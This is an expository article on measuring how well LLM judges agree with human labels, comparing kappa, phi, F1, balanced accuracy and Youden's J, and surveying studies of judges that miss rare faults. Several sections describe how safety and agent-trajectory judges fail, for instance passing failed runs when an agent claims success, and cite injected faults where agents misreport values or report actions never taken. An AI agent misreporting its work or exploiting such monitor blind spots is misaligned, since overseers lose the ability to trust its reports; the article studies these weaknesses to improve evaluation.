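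Kappa's formula is symmetric, so swapping the judge and the reference would turn every miss into a false alarm and leave kappa the same. Rao and Callison-Burch show that this is also true of raw agreement and the correlation coefficients that papers often report with kappa, so adding those doesn't help distinguish misses from false alarms.

On two-label data, most of those additional coefficients are the same number. Pearson's correlation, the phi coefficient, the Matthews correlation coefficient, Spearman's rank correlation and the tie-corrected form of Kendall's rank correlation are all equal. Spearman's is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks, and ranking doesn't change the result here because all the safe responses share one average rank and all the unsafe ones share another. Kendall's compares pairs of responses. The judge and the human labels order a pair the same way only if it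 joins a true positive to a true negative, and in opposite ways only if it joins a false positive to a false negative. Calculating Kendall's from the counts of these pairs gives phi. A paper that reports three of these coefficients therefore provides no more evidence than if it reported one.

Phi does differ from kappa. Both start from the share of responses that the two sides agree are unsafe, minus the share expected by chance. For judge A this is 1% minus 0.1%, or 0.009. Both then divide by an average of the same two numbers, which are the chance rates of the two kinds of disagreement:

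- the reference says unsafe and the judge says safe: 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049
- the judge says unsafe and the reference says safe: 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019

Kappa divides by the ordinary average, 0.034, and comes to 0.265. Phi divides by the geometric mean (the square root of the product), 0.0305, and comes to 0.295. A geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary average, so phi is at least as far from zero as kappa. The two means are equal only when the judge flags exactly as many responses as the reference, so a gap between kappa and phi shows that the judge and the reference flag at different rates.

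The gap between phi and kappa doesn't show whether a judge flags too many responses or too few. Judge A flags too few and has a gap of 0.030, while Judge B flags too many and has a gap of 0.031 (phi 0.649, kappa 0.618). To tell which judge is too lenient, a reader needs the confusion matrix, or each judge's flagging rate and the human rate.

Phi is undefined for the constant judge because the formula for phi would require dividing by zero. An evaluator who drops undefined results from a table would therefore remove the judges that never use the rare label. The coefficients also no longer coincide when there is a third label, such as a verdict that the response can't be assessed.

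### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues compared agreement and kappa for 21 models used as judges, using about 541,000 judgements. The models came from nine providers, and several were released in early 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons in which people chose the better of two responses or declared a tie, the judges matched the human choice 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap between agreement and kappa, which they call "kappa deflation", ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points and averaged 38.6.

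Chance agreement can explain only part of that drop. If people use three labels equally often, as Norman and colleagues say they do on MT-Bench, chance agreement is one third. A judge with 85% agreement would then have a kappa of 0.78, well above the study's figure of about 0.48. The rest of the drop is probably because the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them.

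A kappa of 0.48 with one-third expected agreement implies that the judges matched about 65% of all the labels. Since they matched 85% of the labels on comparisons that weren't ties, they must have matched only about a quarter of the ties. This rough reconstruction suggests that much of the "deflation" is poor recall on ties, which the agreement figure excludes and kappa combines with the other labels.

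The drop was smaller on the other two benchmarks, averaging 23.7 points on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer, and 10.2 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute the larger drop on MT-Bench to its balanced labels. They say balance raises chance agreement, but chance agreement is lowest when the labels are evenly used. With two balanced labels, kappa is twice the agreement minus one, so the drop from agreement to kappa equals the judge's error rate. That fits the RewardBench results well. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on 4.4% of items and its score dropped 5.9 points, while GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 16.9% and its score dropped 20.8.

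The rankings changed between benchmarks as well. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. All the MT-Bench kappas lay within 0.14 of each other, so small differences moved a judge several places. The two benchmarks also involve different kinds of judgement.

Norman and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to compare each judge with itself over repeated runs. Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.992 on MT-Bench, the highest of the judges tested this way. But when it saw every pair in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Used this way, alpha measures only how consistently a judge repeats itself, so a judge that gave the same labels on every run would score 1 even if it missed the same 40 unsafe responses each time.

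Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa or alpha as the main figure instead of raw agreement. For a judge with two labels, this is a clear improvement because it exposes a judge that always gives the same label. However, it would not have exposed the judge that missed all 30 partial successes.

### Choosing kappa because a class is rare

Researchers sometimes cite class imbalance as a reason for using kappa. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested judges on replies to simulated users with psychosis. They expected the judges to answer "no" much more often than "yes", and preferred kappa to the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) because kappa "handles class imbalance in a robust manner".

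F1 and kappa give similar results when the positive class is rare. Judge A has an F1 of 0.29 and a kappa of 0.26, and judge B has an F1 of 0.64 and a kappa of 0.62. Unlike F1, kappa doesn't depend on which class counts as positive. If the evaluator made "safe" the positive class, judge A's F1 would rise to 0.97, while its kappa would stay at 0.26. Kappa is robust to imbalance in that sense, so it was a sensible choice. But the same judge's kappa can still change with prevalence.

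In the study, two people judged 64 replies (four models' answers to each of 16 messages) on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Each person gave 448 verdicts. The kappa between them was 0.80, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. Against the agreed labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. A majority vote of the three had a kappa of 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

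Reese and colleagues use a scale on which values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" agreement. Such labels are risky when prevalence varies, because the judge with 90% recall and 95% specificity would be "almost perfect" at 50% prevalence but only "fair" at 1%.

Reese and colleagues also report kappa for each criterion, which guards against the pooling problem. The vote's kappa was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the delusion. They suggest that embellishment is more abstract and harder to recognise, which is plausible. A criterion could also have a low kappa because few of the 64 replies met it, even if it is no harder to judge. One or two missed cases would then change the score a lot. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how many replies met each criterion, how many of those the judge found, and how many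 false alarms there were.

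## Reporting recall and errors class by class

A confusion matrix contains all of those counts for every class. Readers can calculate raw agreement, kappa, F1 or balanced accuracy from it, but they can't recover the matrix from any one of those numbers. If an evaluator publishes only a summary, nobody else can check which classes the judge misses or which labels it overuses.

### Reading along the rows and down the columns

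*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on questions about South Korean fire-safety rules. GPT-4o judged each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the National Fire Agency's official reply. To check the judge, two of the researchers rated answers that GPT-4o itself had written. The judge and the humans agreed on 88.3% of them. The table gives percentages of all rated answers.

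| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference: correct | 61.2 | 10.8 | 72.0 |
| Reference: incorrect | 0.9 | 27.1 | 28.0 |
| Total | 62.1 | 37.9 | 100 |

Each row shows how the judge labeled the answers in one reference class. People accepted 72% of the answers, and the judge accepted 61.2/72, or 85%, of those. It rejected 27.1/28, or 96.8%, of the answers that people rejected.

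Each column shows how often one of the judge's labels is right. This judge is right 98.6% of the time when it marks an answer correct (61.2/62.1), but only 71.5% of the time when it marks one incorrect (27.1/37.9).

The judge is therefore too strict. It passes 62.1% of the answers, while people pass 72.0%, so relying on it would understate the model's performance by about ten points. Most of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested on student programs were instead too lenient.

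Chae and colleagues found that the judge mostly rejected good answers when the official reply was short. In one case, a person asked whether a vehicle ramp open to the outside air could go without fire detectors. The agency replied that an exemption might apply and advised asking the local fire station. GPT-4o listed eight kinds of exempt place, including the relevant one. The human raters accepted this answer, but the judge rejected it, probably because it went well beyond the official reply.

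The paper calls 10.8% a false-negative rate, but that figure is a share of all answers. The false negatives are 15% of the answers that people accepted. The difference matters far more for a rare class. In the running example, Judge A misses 40 unsafe responses, which is 4% of all responses but 80% of the unsafe ones.

With more than two classes, a row also shows which labels the judge gave to the items it missed. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into the runs of a scripted customer-support agent, so the correct label for each of the 400 runs was known in advance. In 50 runs, the agent looked up the policy for a product code that did not exist. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, told to check every step, flagged all 50 as faulty but labelled 35 of them "wrong tool". Its recall on these runs was 100% for "faulty" and at most 30% for this type of fault. Mohammadi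 points out that the two fault types overlap, since looking up a policy for an invented product is also a useless step.

### A judge with seven labels

*Architecture Matters* (2026) tested question-answering systems after planting false passages in the documents they searched. A GPT-5-mini judge sorted the answers into seven categories and agreed with human labels on 86.5% of 384 answers, with a kappa of 0.795. The paper gives the recall, precision and number of human labels for each category, and the other counts below follow from those.

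| Category | Human labels | Judge labels | Matches | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct and confident | 210 | 199 | 189 | 90% | 95% |
| Correct, and points out the conflict | 16 | 33 | 16 | 100% | 48% |
| Correct but uncertain | 13 | 5 | 2 | 15% | 40% |
| Undecided between answers | 56 | 63 | 47 | 84% | 75% |
| Wrong but uncertain | 3 | 2 | 2 | 67% | 100% |
| Wrong and confident | 57 | 61 | 55 | 96% | 90% |
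| No answer | 29 | 21 | 21 | 72% | 100% |

The judge found only 2 of the 13 answers that were correct but uncertain. It found all 16 that pointed out the conflict, the behaviour the researchers most wanted to see, but it used that label 33 times. Counting the judge's labels would therefore give about twice the true number of these answers, as the paper warns.

For its main results, *Architecture Matters* merges "correct but uncertain" with "correct and confident", and also merges the two "wrong" categories. This raises agreement to 88.0% and kappa to 0.811 without changing the judge's labels. Merging is reasonable if the evaluator doesn't need to know how confident a correct answer was. But the merged figures can't show that the judge almost never recognises uncertainty in correct answers.

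### What the averages hide

Researchers often reduce a table like this to a single average. For this judge, that average can range from 74% to 86%, depending on how much weight each class gets.

| Summary | How it combines the classes | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Raw agreement | Every item counts equally | 86.5% |
| Weighted F1 | Average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size | 86.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | Plain average of the classes' recalls | 75.0% |
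| Macro-F1 | Plain average of the classes' F1 scores | 73.7% |

Raw agreement and weighted F1 are high because more than half of the items belong to one easy class. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy. Opitz also proves that micro-F1, which pools the counts of all classes before calculating F1, equals accuracy when every item has exactly one label. Reporting accuracy, weighted F1 and micro-F1 together gives readers almost no information about the rare classes.

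A macro average gives every class the same weight, however few items it has. This makes a rare class more visible, but less so as the number of classes grows. With two classes, zero recall on one limits balanced accuracy to 50%. With fifteen classes, a judge could have 95% recall on fourteen, miss the last one completely and still score 88.7%, the same as a judge with 88.7% recall on every class.

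*Validate Your Authority* (2026) shows that a model can have a high overall score and still fail on many classes. It tested whether language models can classify how later court decisions treat earlier ones, using fifteen labels. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an overall score of 0.79 but an F1 of zero on seven labels, including "Reversed by", which is important to lawyers. With seven zeros, macro-F1 can't exceed 8/15, or 0.53, so in this case a macro average would have indicated a problem.

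An average can also favour an uneven classifier. Opitz re-examined a 2017 competition in which 37 systems classified the sentiment of tweets as positive, negative or neutral. One of the two joint winners had recalls of 88%, 51% and 65% on the three classes. The system in fifth place had 70%, 64% and 67%, but its average was 1.2 points lower. Opitz suggests using the geometric mean of the recalls when every class matters, because it penalises low values more heavily and is zero if any recall is zero. A simpler precaution is to print the lowest recall beside the average. For the seven-label judge, the lowest recall would be 15%.

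Another problem with macro-F1 is that two formulas share the name. One averages the classes' F1 scores. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. For the seven-label judge, the first gives 73.7% and the second gives 76.6%, and Opitz cites a proof that the gap can be as large as 50 points. Fewer than a quarter of the 42 competition papers Opitz checked gave a formula for their metric.

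Even for a single class, F1 can hide what kind of error the judge makes. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a language model labelled text according to a written codebook, and every class had an F1 between about 0.67 and 0.75. But the fallback class, "Descriptive", had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.82, because the model was giving that label to many items from other classes. The researchers narrowed the definition of "Descriptive". On 321 held-out items, its F1 fell slightly, from 0.623 to 0.605, while macro-F1 rose from 0.651 to 0.679. Someone who looked only at the F1 of "Descriptive" would have thought the revision had failed.

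F1 also ignores true negatives, so it can be high for a judge that flags everything. Mohammadi's weakest judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 that had no fault. Its F1 was still 0.852 because three quarters of the runs were faulty. If only 5% had been faulty, a judge that flagged every run would have had an F1 of about 0.10. Llama 3.1 8B's balanced accuracy was 49.5%, slightly below the 50% a judge would get by giving every run the same label.

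### The case for balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues argue that evaluators should choose judges by balanced accuracy. They base this on the judge's purpose, which in their setting is to compare violation rates between models.

Suppose a share of a model's responses, the true rate, are violations. The judge flags some of these, in proportion to its recall. It also flags some of the acceptable responses, in proportion to its false-alarm rate. Together these make up the share of responses that the judge flags:

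measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

For judge A, this gives 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.0105 × 0.95, or 2%, although 5% of the responses are unsafe. Evaluators can also solve the equation for the true rate if they know both error rates well enough.

Now suppose the same judge labels a second model. Subtracting one model's equation from the other's gives:

measured difference = (recall − false-alarm rate) × true difference

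The factor in brackets is Youden's J, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags violations and acceptable responses at the same rate. If 5% of one model's responses are unsafe and 15% of another's, the true difference is ten percentage points. The measured difference would be about 1.9 points with Judge A, which has a J of 0.19, and about 8.5 points with Judge B, which has a J of 0.85.

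Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) ÷ 2, so it always ranks judges in the same order as J. It also has two properties that Collot and colleagues want. It doesn't depend on which class counts as positive, and it doesn't change with prevalence as long as the judge's recall on each class stays the same. Raw agreement and macro-F1 lack the second property, and precision and F1 lack both.

They illustrate the argument with two judges and 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which were violations.

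| | High-recall judge | Cautious judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations caught (of 83) | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms (of 917) | 133 | 69 |
| Precision | 32% | 41% |
| Raw agreement | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The cautious judge scores higher on raw agreement, F1 and macro-F1, while the other judge, which catches 16 more violations, scores higher on balanced accuracy. A judge that always gave the same label would have agreed with 91.7% of the human labels, more than either of them.

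Collot and colleagues then simulated 100,000 choices between three judges. In each, they gave five imaginary models true violation rates between 1% and 50%, and checked which judge ordered the most pairs of models correctly. They also scored the judges on a separate labelled sample and recorded how often that judge came first on each metric.

| Metric used to choose | Chose the best judge | Average loss in correctly ordered pairs |
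|---|---:|---:|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Raw agreement | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

When violations made up 0.5% to 5% of the labelled sample, raw agreement became the worst of the four metrics, and its average loss was more than twice as high as in balanced samples.

The simulation supports balanced accuracy over the alternatives, but its judges and models are not very realistic. Collot and colleagues drew each judge's recall and false-alarm rate independently between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges flag acceptable responses more often than violations. Few evaluators would consider using such a judge. Violations were rare in some of the labelled samples, but they were usually common among the models being compared, with an average true rate of about 25%. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about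 comparing models that misbehave 1% of the time.

### Equal J, unequal noise

Youden's J shows how much of a true difference between two models appears in their measured rates. To tell the models apart, an evaluator also needs the measured difference to be large relative to random variation, which false alarms increase.

A judge with a recall of 0.6 and no false alarms has the same J (0.6) and balanced accuracy (80%) as a judge with a recall of 1.0 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4. The table shows the results each judge would give for two models whose true rates are 1% and 2%, based on 1,000 responses from each model.

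| | Recall 0.6, false-alarm rate 0 | Recall 1.0, false-alarm rate 0.4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Measured rate, first model | 0.6% | 40.6% |
| Measured rate, second model | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Measured difference | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.4 points | 2.2 points |

The variance of a measured rate *m* from *n* responses is m(1 − m)/n. For the first model, m(1 − m) is 0.006 × 0.994, or about 0.006, with the judge that has no false alarms, and 0.406 × 0.594, or about 0.241, with the judge that has them. The second judge would therefore need about 40 times as many responses to estimate the rate with the same standard error. At a true rate of 50%, the two variances are equal, so the problem is specific to rare behaviour.

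A better measure for this purpose is J divided by the square root of m(1 − m), which compares the surviving difference with the noise. At 8.3% prevalence, Collot and colleagues' two judges score almost the same, with 1.55 for the high-recall judge and 1.53 for the cautious one. At 1% prevalence, the cautious judge scores higher, 1.81 to 1.71, even though its balanced accuracy is six points lower.

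Their other example, at 20% prevalence, is less favourable to their argument. One judge catches 50 of 200 positives with 20 false alarms, and the other catches 40 with none. The first judge's balanced accuracy is about one point higher. But to detect a small difference between models near that prevalence, an evaluator would need about a third more responses with the first judge than with the second.

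Raw agreement is still a poor measure because it can favour a judge that detects nothing. But balanced accuracy alone is not enough to choose a judge for a rare class either, even when the only aim is to compare models. The evaluator needs recall and the false-alarm rate separately, and a rough idea of how common the class is.

The argument for J also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, for example if a judge favours responses from related models. When violations are rare, even a small difference in false-alarm rates can make equally compliant models look different. If two models both break a policy 1% of the time, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of one model's acceptable responses and 3% of the other's, the second model will appear about two percentage points worse.

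False-alarm rates can also vary between kinds of response. One of Mohammadi's judges saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left that reply unchanged, so the judge could not detect them, yet it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each type. It did so because it flagged some kinds of reply more than others. Among fault-free runs, it flagged 13 of the 17 that ended in a full refund but none of the 50 in three other scenarios. Subtracting its overall false-alarm rate of 33% from its highest recall, 76%, would leave 43 percentage points that look like skill. Mohammadi instead compares each faulty run with the same run before the fault was inserted, and the difference is zero.

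### When precision or costs should decide

Precision matters more when a team reads every flagged response, or when a flag blocks a user's request, than when a judge is used to compare models. In the example with a 1% true rate, the judge with perfect recall would find all 10 violations in 1,000 responses, along with 396 false alarms. That might suit a team with time to read 406 responses, but a company that suspended an account for every flag would do much better with the judge that catches six violations and raises no false alarms.

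Precision from a validation sample may not hold in use, because it depends on prevalence. Recall and the false-alarm rate usually carry over better, and an evaluator can combine them with an estimate of the prevalence in use:

precision = recall × prevalence ÷ measured rate

When violations are rare, precision is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught 85.7% of the faults and raised no false alarms in 100 fault-free runs, but that result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, the judge's precision could be anywhere from about 55% to 100%.

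When both kinds of error matter, the evaluator has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Each summary metric already implies a ratio. Raw agreement gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that J gives one miss the same weight as (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence false alarms, which is 19 at 5% prevalence and 99 at 1%.

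Smits doubts that these ratios reflect what people want. An oncologist would hardly consider a missed lung cancer less serious in men than in women because the disease is more common in men, yet J implies that. But Smits accepts that J can suit screening for a rare disease, where a false alarm leads only to a visit to the doctor. A first pass over a model's responses, with people checking the flags, is similar.

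In Collot and colleagues' example, the high-recall judge catches 16 more violations than the cautious judge and raises 64 more false alarms. It is the better choice only for an evaluator who would accept more than four false alarms for each extra violation caught. Choosing by J means accepting up to 11, because the prevalence is 8.3%. It is better to choose a limit openly, even a rough one, than to accept the one the metric implies.

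### What a validation report should contain

Rao and Callison-Burch end their survey with a checklist of eleven reporting practices, nearly all of which need only the counts that a validation already produces. For a rare class, the most important item is the full confusion matrix, reported in counts and not just percentages. In the fire-safety study, the 0.9% of answers that the judge wrongly accepted could be one answer or several, and the uncertainty about the judge's leniency depends on that number.

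Each rate should come with its counts and an interval, and raw agreement with the constant judge's score. For judge A, such a report could be as short as this:

| | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe responses flagged (recall) | 10 of 50 | 20% | 10% to 34% |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 10 of 20 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| Safe responses flagged (false-alarm rate) | 10 of 950 | 1.1% | 0.5% to 1.9% |
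| Raw agreement | 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 93% to 96% |
| Raw agreement of a constant judge | 950 of 1,000 | 95% | |

Some classes have too few cases for a rate to mean much. Azamnouri et al. (2026), in *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, used a judge to decide whether job advertisements asked for collaboration skills. They report a recall of 0.75 for advertisements that did not, but the test set had only four of these. The judge got three right, which gives a 95% interval of 19% to 99%. Writing "3 of 4, not estimable" would be clearer. The three "wrong but uncertain" answers in *Architecture Matters* are also too few to estimate a rate. Averaging such a class into a macro score gives its three answers as much weight as a class of 210.

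Rao and Callison-Burch recommend marking a criterion "NA", with its counts, when either the human labels or the judge's labels never vary. This is right for phi and the other coefficients that are undefined in that case. But if people found 50 unsafe responses and the judge never flags anything, its recall is still defined. It is 0 of 50, and reporting "NA" instead would hide the failure that the validation should detect.

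Abstentions, where the judge or a human labeller declines to assess a response, need similar care. Rao and Callison-Burch describe three ways to handle them, using a worked example of 100 items. The same labels give 71% agreement if abstentions are left out, 70% if they are counted as negative verdicts and 60% if they are kept as a third class.

The choice of how to count abstentions can matter much more for the recall of a rare class. Suppose a judge flags 10 of 50 unsafe responses, passes 10 as safe and abstains on 30. Leaving out the abstentions gives a recall of 50%, while counting them as "not flagged" gives 20%. If people review every abstention, the judge and the reviewers together could catch up to 40 of the 50. Evaluators should therefore report which method they used and the number of abstentions in each reference class. A judge could abstain on only 3% of all responses but on more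 than half of the unsafe ones. Evaluators should report ties and unusable outputs in the same way.

Finally, a report on a judge with several criteria should state the level at which it averages agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch describe three options: pooling all verdicts, averaging over criteria, and combining the verdicts on each response into one result, such as a pass only if it meets every criterion, then measuring agreement on that result. The results can differ greatly between levels. A judge that is right on 95% of verdicts for each of ten criteria, with independent errors, gets all ten right for only about 60% of responses. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting all three levels when there are more than a handful of criteria.

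## How a judge comes to miss a rare category

A confusion matrix can show that a judge misses most of a rare class, but several problems produce the same row of counts. The judge may pass nearly everything, or have no label for the fault it found. It may never have received the part of the record that contains the fault, or may apply a definition from its training instead of the one in its instructions. An evaluator who misreads the cause could pay for a stronger model when the problem was a category missing from the rubric.

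### A lean towards accepting

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 small models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) as judges of answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions. Each judge received the question, the correct answer and a student model's answer, and decided whether the student's answer was right. When verdicts were limited to ten tokens (a few words), the three best judges agreed with an automatic check on 89% to 90% of answers. They made 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting a wrong answer.

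That split understates the lean toward accepting answers, because there were fewer wrong answers than right ones. The student models' scores imply that about 32% of the answers were wrong. The best judge, Phi-4, misjudged 10.5% of answers. If its errors split the same way, it accepted about a fifth of the wrong answers and rejected 5% to 6% of the right ones.

The judge's two error rates are a better guide to whether it is too strict or too lenient than the split between its two kinds of mistake. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, a judge with the same error rates would have made about 84% of its mistakes by rejecting right answers, and someone who looked only at the mistakes might have called it too strict.

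Larger models lean the same way. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had 27 models judge 1,019 recorded runs of AI agents carrying out tasks on computers and phones. People had labelled 43% of the runs successful. Across all the judges, accepting a failed run was three times as common as rejecting a successful one. Among the strongest judges, it was about twice as common. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of the successful runs but rejected only 46% of the failed ones.

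Sun and colleagues changed the judges' input to find out what the verdicts depended on. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing the screenshots changed 5% to 7%, no more than the 6% to 9% that changed when the same judge relabelled the same run with some randomness. The judges relied mainly on the agent's account, so a failed run that ended with a claim of success was likely to pass. Laddha and colleagues describe a similar problem in Qwen2.5-3B. Its accuracy on one maths benchmark fell from 96% to 85.5% when it reasoned at length, and the errors were concentrated on answers with partly correct working and a wrong result.

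Some judges lean towards rejecting instead. The strictest in the *OSReward* study rejected 92% of failed runs but accepted only 73% of successful ones, or about 45 wrong acceptances and 119 wrong rejections. A lean towards accepting lowers recall on the rare class only when the judge should reject that class. If successes were rare, the same lean would raise their recall, but the judge would also count some failed runs as successes.

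When this is the cause, the judge misses faults of every kind at a much higher rate than it rejects good responses, as most judges did in Jain and colleagues' study of student programs. The wording of the prompt can also change how readily a weaker judge accepts responses. When Laddha and colleagues told judges to act as a supportive teacher who gives partial credit, LLaMA 3.1 8B began accepting wrong answers with plausible working, and its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, while Qwen3-14B's fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

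### No label for the fault

A judge can also detect a fault and have nowhere to record it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. A judge gave each test conversation a separate pass or fail for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could also note a suspected bug.

People who read the transcripts found 30 recurring problems. Half were in areas that none of the three criteria covered, such as the agent losing track of what was in the cart or mishandling the customer's confirmation of an order. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes, 114 of which described a problem with confirmation or the cart. It filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice. It also used brand voice for a scenario in which a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and then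 told the agent to confirm the order anyway.

The study also reports two recall figures, which are much weaker evidence about the judge. In one batch, the automated system caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people had found (22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the system's release gate caught none of 23 confirmed defects, but the gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule, so it would have let all 23 defects through even if the judge had marked every one.

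The 114 notes don't provide a recall figure either. The researchers sorted them by keyword and did not check them against human labels, so some may be false alarms, and the judge may have overlooked other defects. But they are good evidence of misfiling, because the same judge wrote both the note and the label.

An evaluator can recognise this cause by reading the judge's explanations next to its labels. If the explanation describes the fault but the label is for something else, the rubric probably lacks a category for that fault. If the rubric has a suitable label but the judge confused it with a similar one, perhaps because of surface cues, the judge will probably justify the wrong label in its explanation.

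Zhang and colleagues suggest adding criteria for the missing areas and connecting them to the gate. They predict that this would correct many labels but catch few of the faults that depend on several turns, such as a confirmation that refers to an earlier version of the order. For those, they propose giving the judge the cart's contents before and after each turn. They have not tested either change.

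### Missing evidence

A judge can't detect a fault that leaves no trace in what it receives. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured how missing evidence affects judges of AI agents that work with electronic health records. The agents' tasks, such as looking up a laboratory result or ordering a potassium replacement, came mostly from MedAgentBench, a benchmark of 300 physician-written tasks on a simulated record system.

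Ghafouri began with 193 correct runs, 137 from two AI agents and 56 scripted. Each had passed the benchmark's own grader and a stricter set of rule-based checks. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, each with a single fault of one of eight types, and had six open-weight models judge the originals and the copies separately. Another 60 copies tested whether the judges reacted to any change at all. These contained only harmless edits, such as a trailing zero after a number, and the judges mostly didn't react to them.

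The main measure was paired discrimination, which Ghafouri took from Mohammadi's work on customer-support agents:

paired discrimination = (pairs where the judge flags only the faulty run − pairs where it flags only the original) ÷ all pairs

Pairs in which the judge flags both runs or neither add zero to the score, so paired discrimination equals the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of originals flagged. This is Youden's J calculated on matched pairs. A judge that flags 50 of 60 faulty runs and 45 of the 60 originals has a recall of 83% but a paired discrimination of only 0.08.

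As in Mohammadi's study, the expected result is zero for any fault that changes nothing in the judge's input, however capable the model is.

The table shows the averages for the six judges when they had instructions to check each step.

| What the judge received | Faults that left the answer unchanged | Faults that changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
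| The same, plus the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When the judges saw only the final answer, they could not detect even the faults that changed it, because they had nothing to compare it with. When they were told to give an overall verdict instead of checking each step, the result was still about zero, and they flagged 56% of correct runs.

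Measuring only recall would have hidden this failure. Under those overall instructions, the answer-only judges flagged 89% of the 12 most dangerous faults. None of the 12 changed the final answer, so the judges could not tell these runs from the correct versions.

Some faults were hard to catch even with the full record. The table compares the judges with the rule-based checks, which could use the health records but not the benchmark's correct answers.

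| Fault | Runs | Average recall of the judges | Majority vote of the judges | Rule-based checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% |
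| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong clinical code | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% |

The benchmark's own grader passed all 38 runs that skipped a laboratory check, while the majority vote caught 95% of them. The vote and the rule-based checks together caught 97% of all faults, compared with 87% for the vote alone.

Misreported values were the hardest faults to detect, and voting lowered recall on them. Adding the agent's reasoning reduced paired discrimination on these faults by 0.18, perhaps because the judges relied on the agent's account over the record. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts reviewed, the judge's own explanation included the contradiction between the reported value and the record. The judges also had a label for this fault, so a bias towards accepting runs seems a more likely cause of those nine errors than missing evidence or a missing label.

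### Size, medical training and false warnings

Ghafouri's judges also differed from one another when they all had the full record and the same instructions.

| Judge | Paired discrimination | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.67 | 87% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.81 | 89% | 5% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.69 | 71% | 1% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.77 | 96% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 85% | 3% |
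| MedGemma 27B | 0.73 | 78% | 3% |

The larger model did better in both the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families, but for different reasons. Qwen3 32B raised far fewer false alarms than Qwen3 8B, with nearly the same recall. The larger gpt-oss model caught many more faults than the smaller one but also raised many more false alarms. The intervals for the two gpt-oss models overlap, so their difference in paired discrimination is uncertain.

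MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with medical training, did worse than the general model. It missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while every other judge caught all nine. Combining all six judges raised paired discrimination only to about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped.

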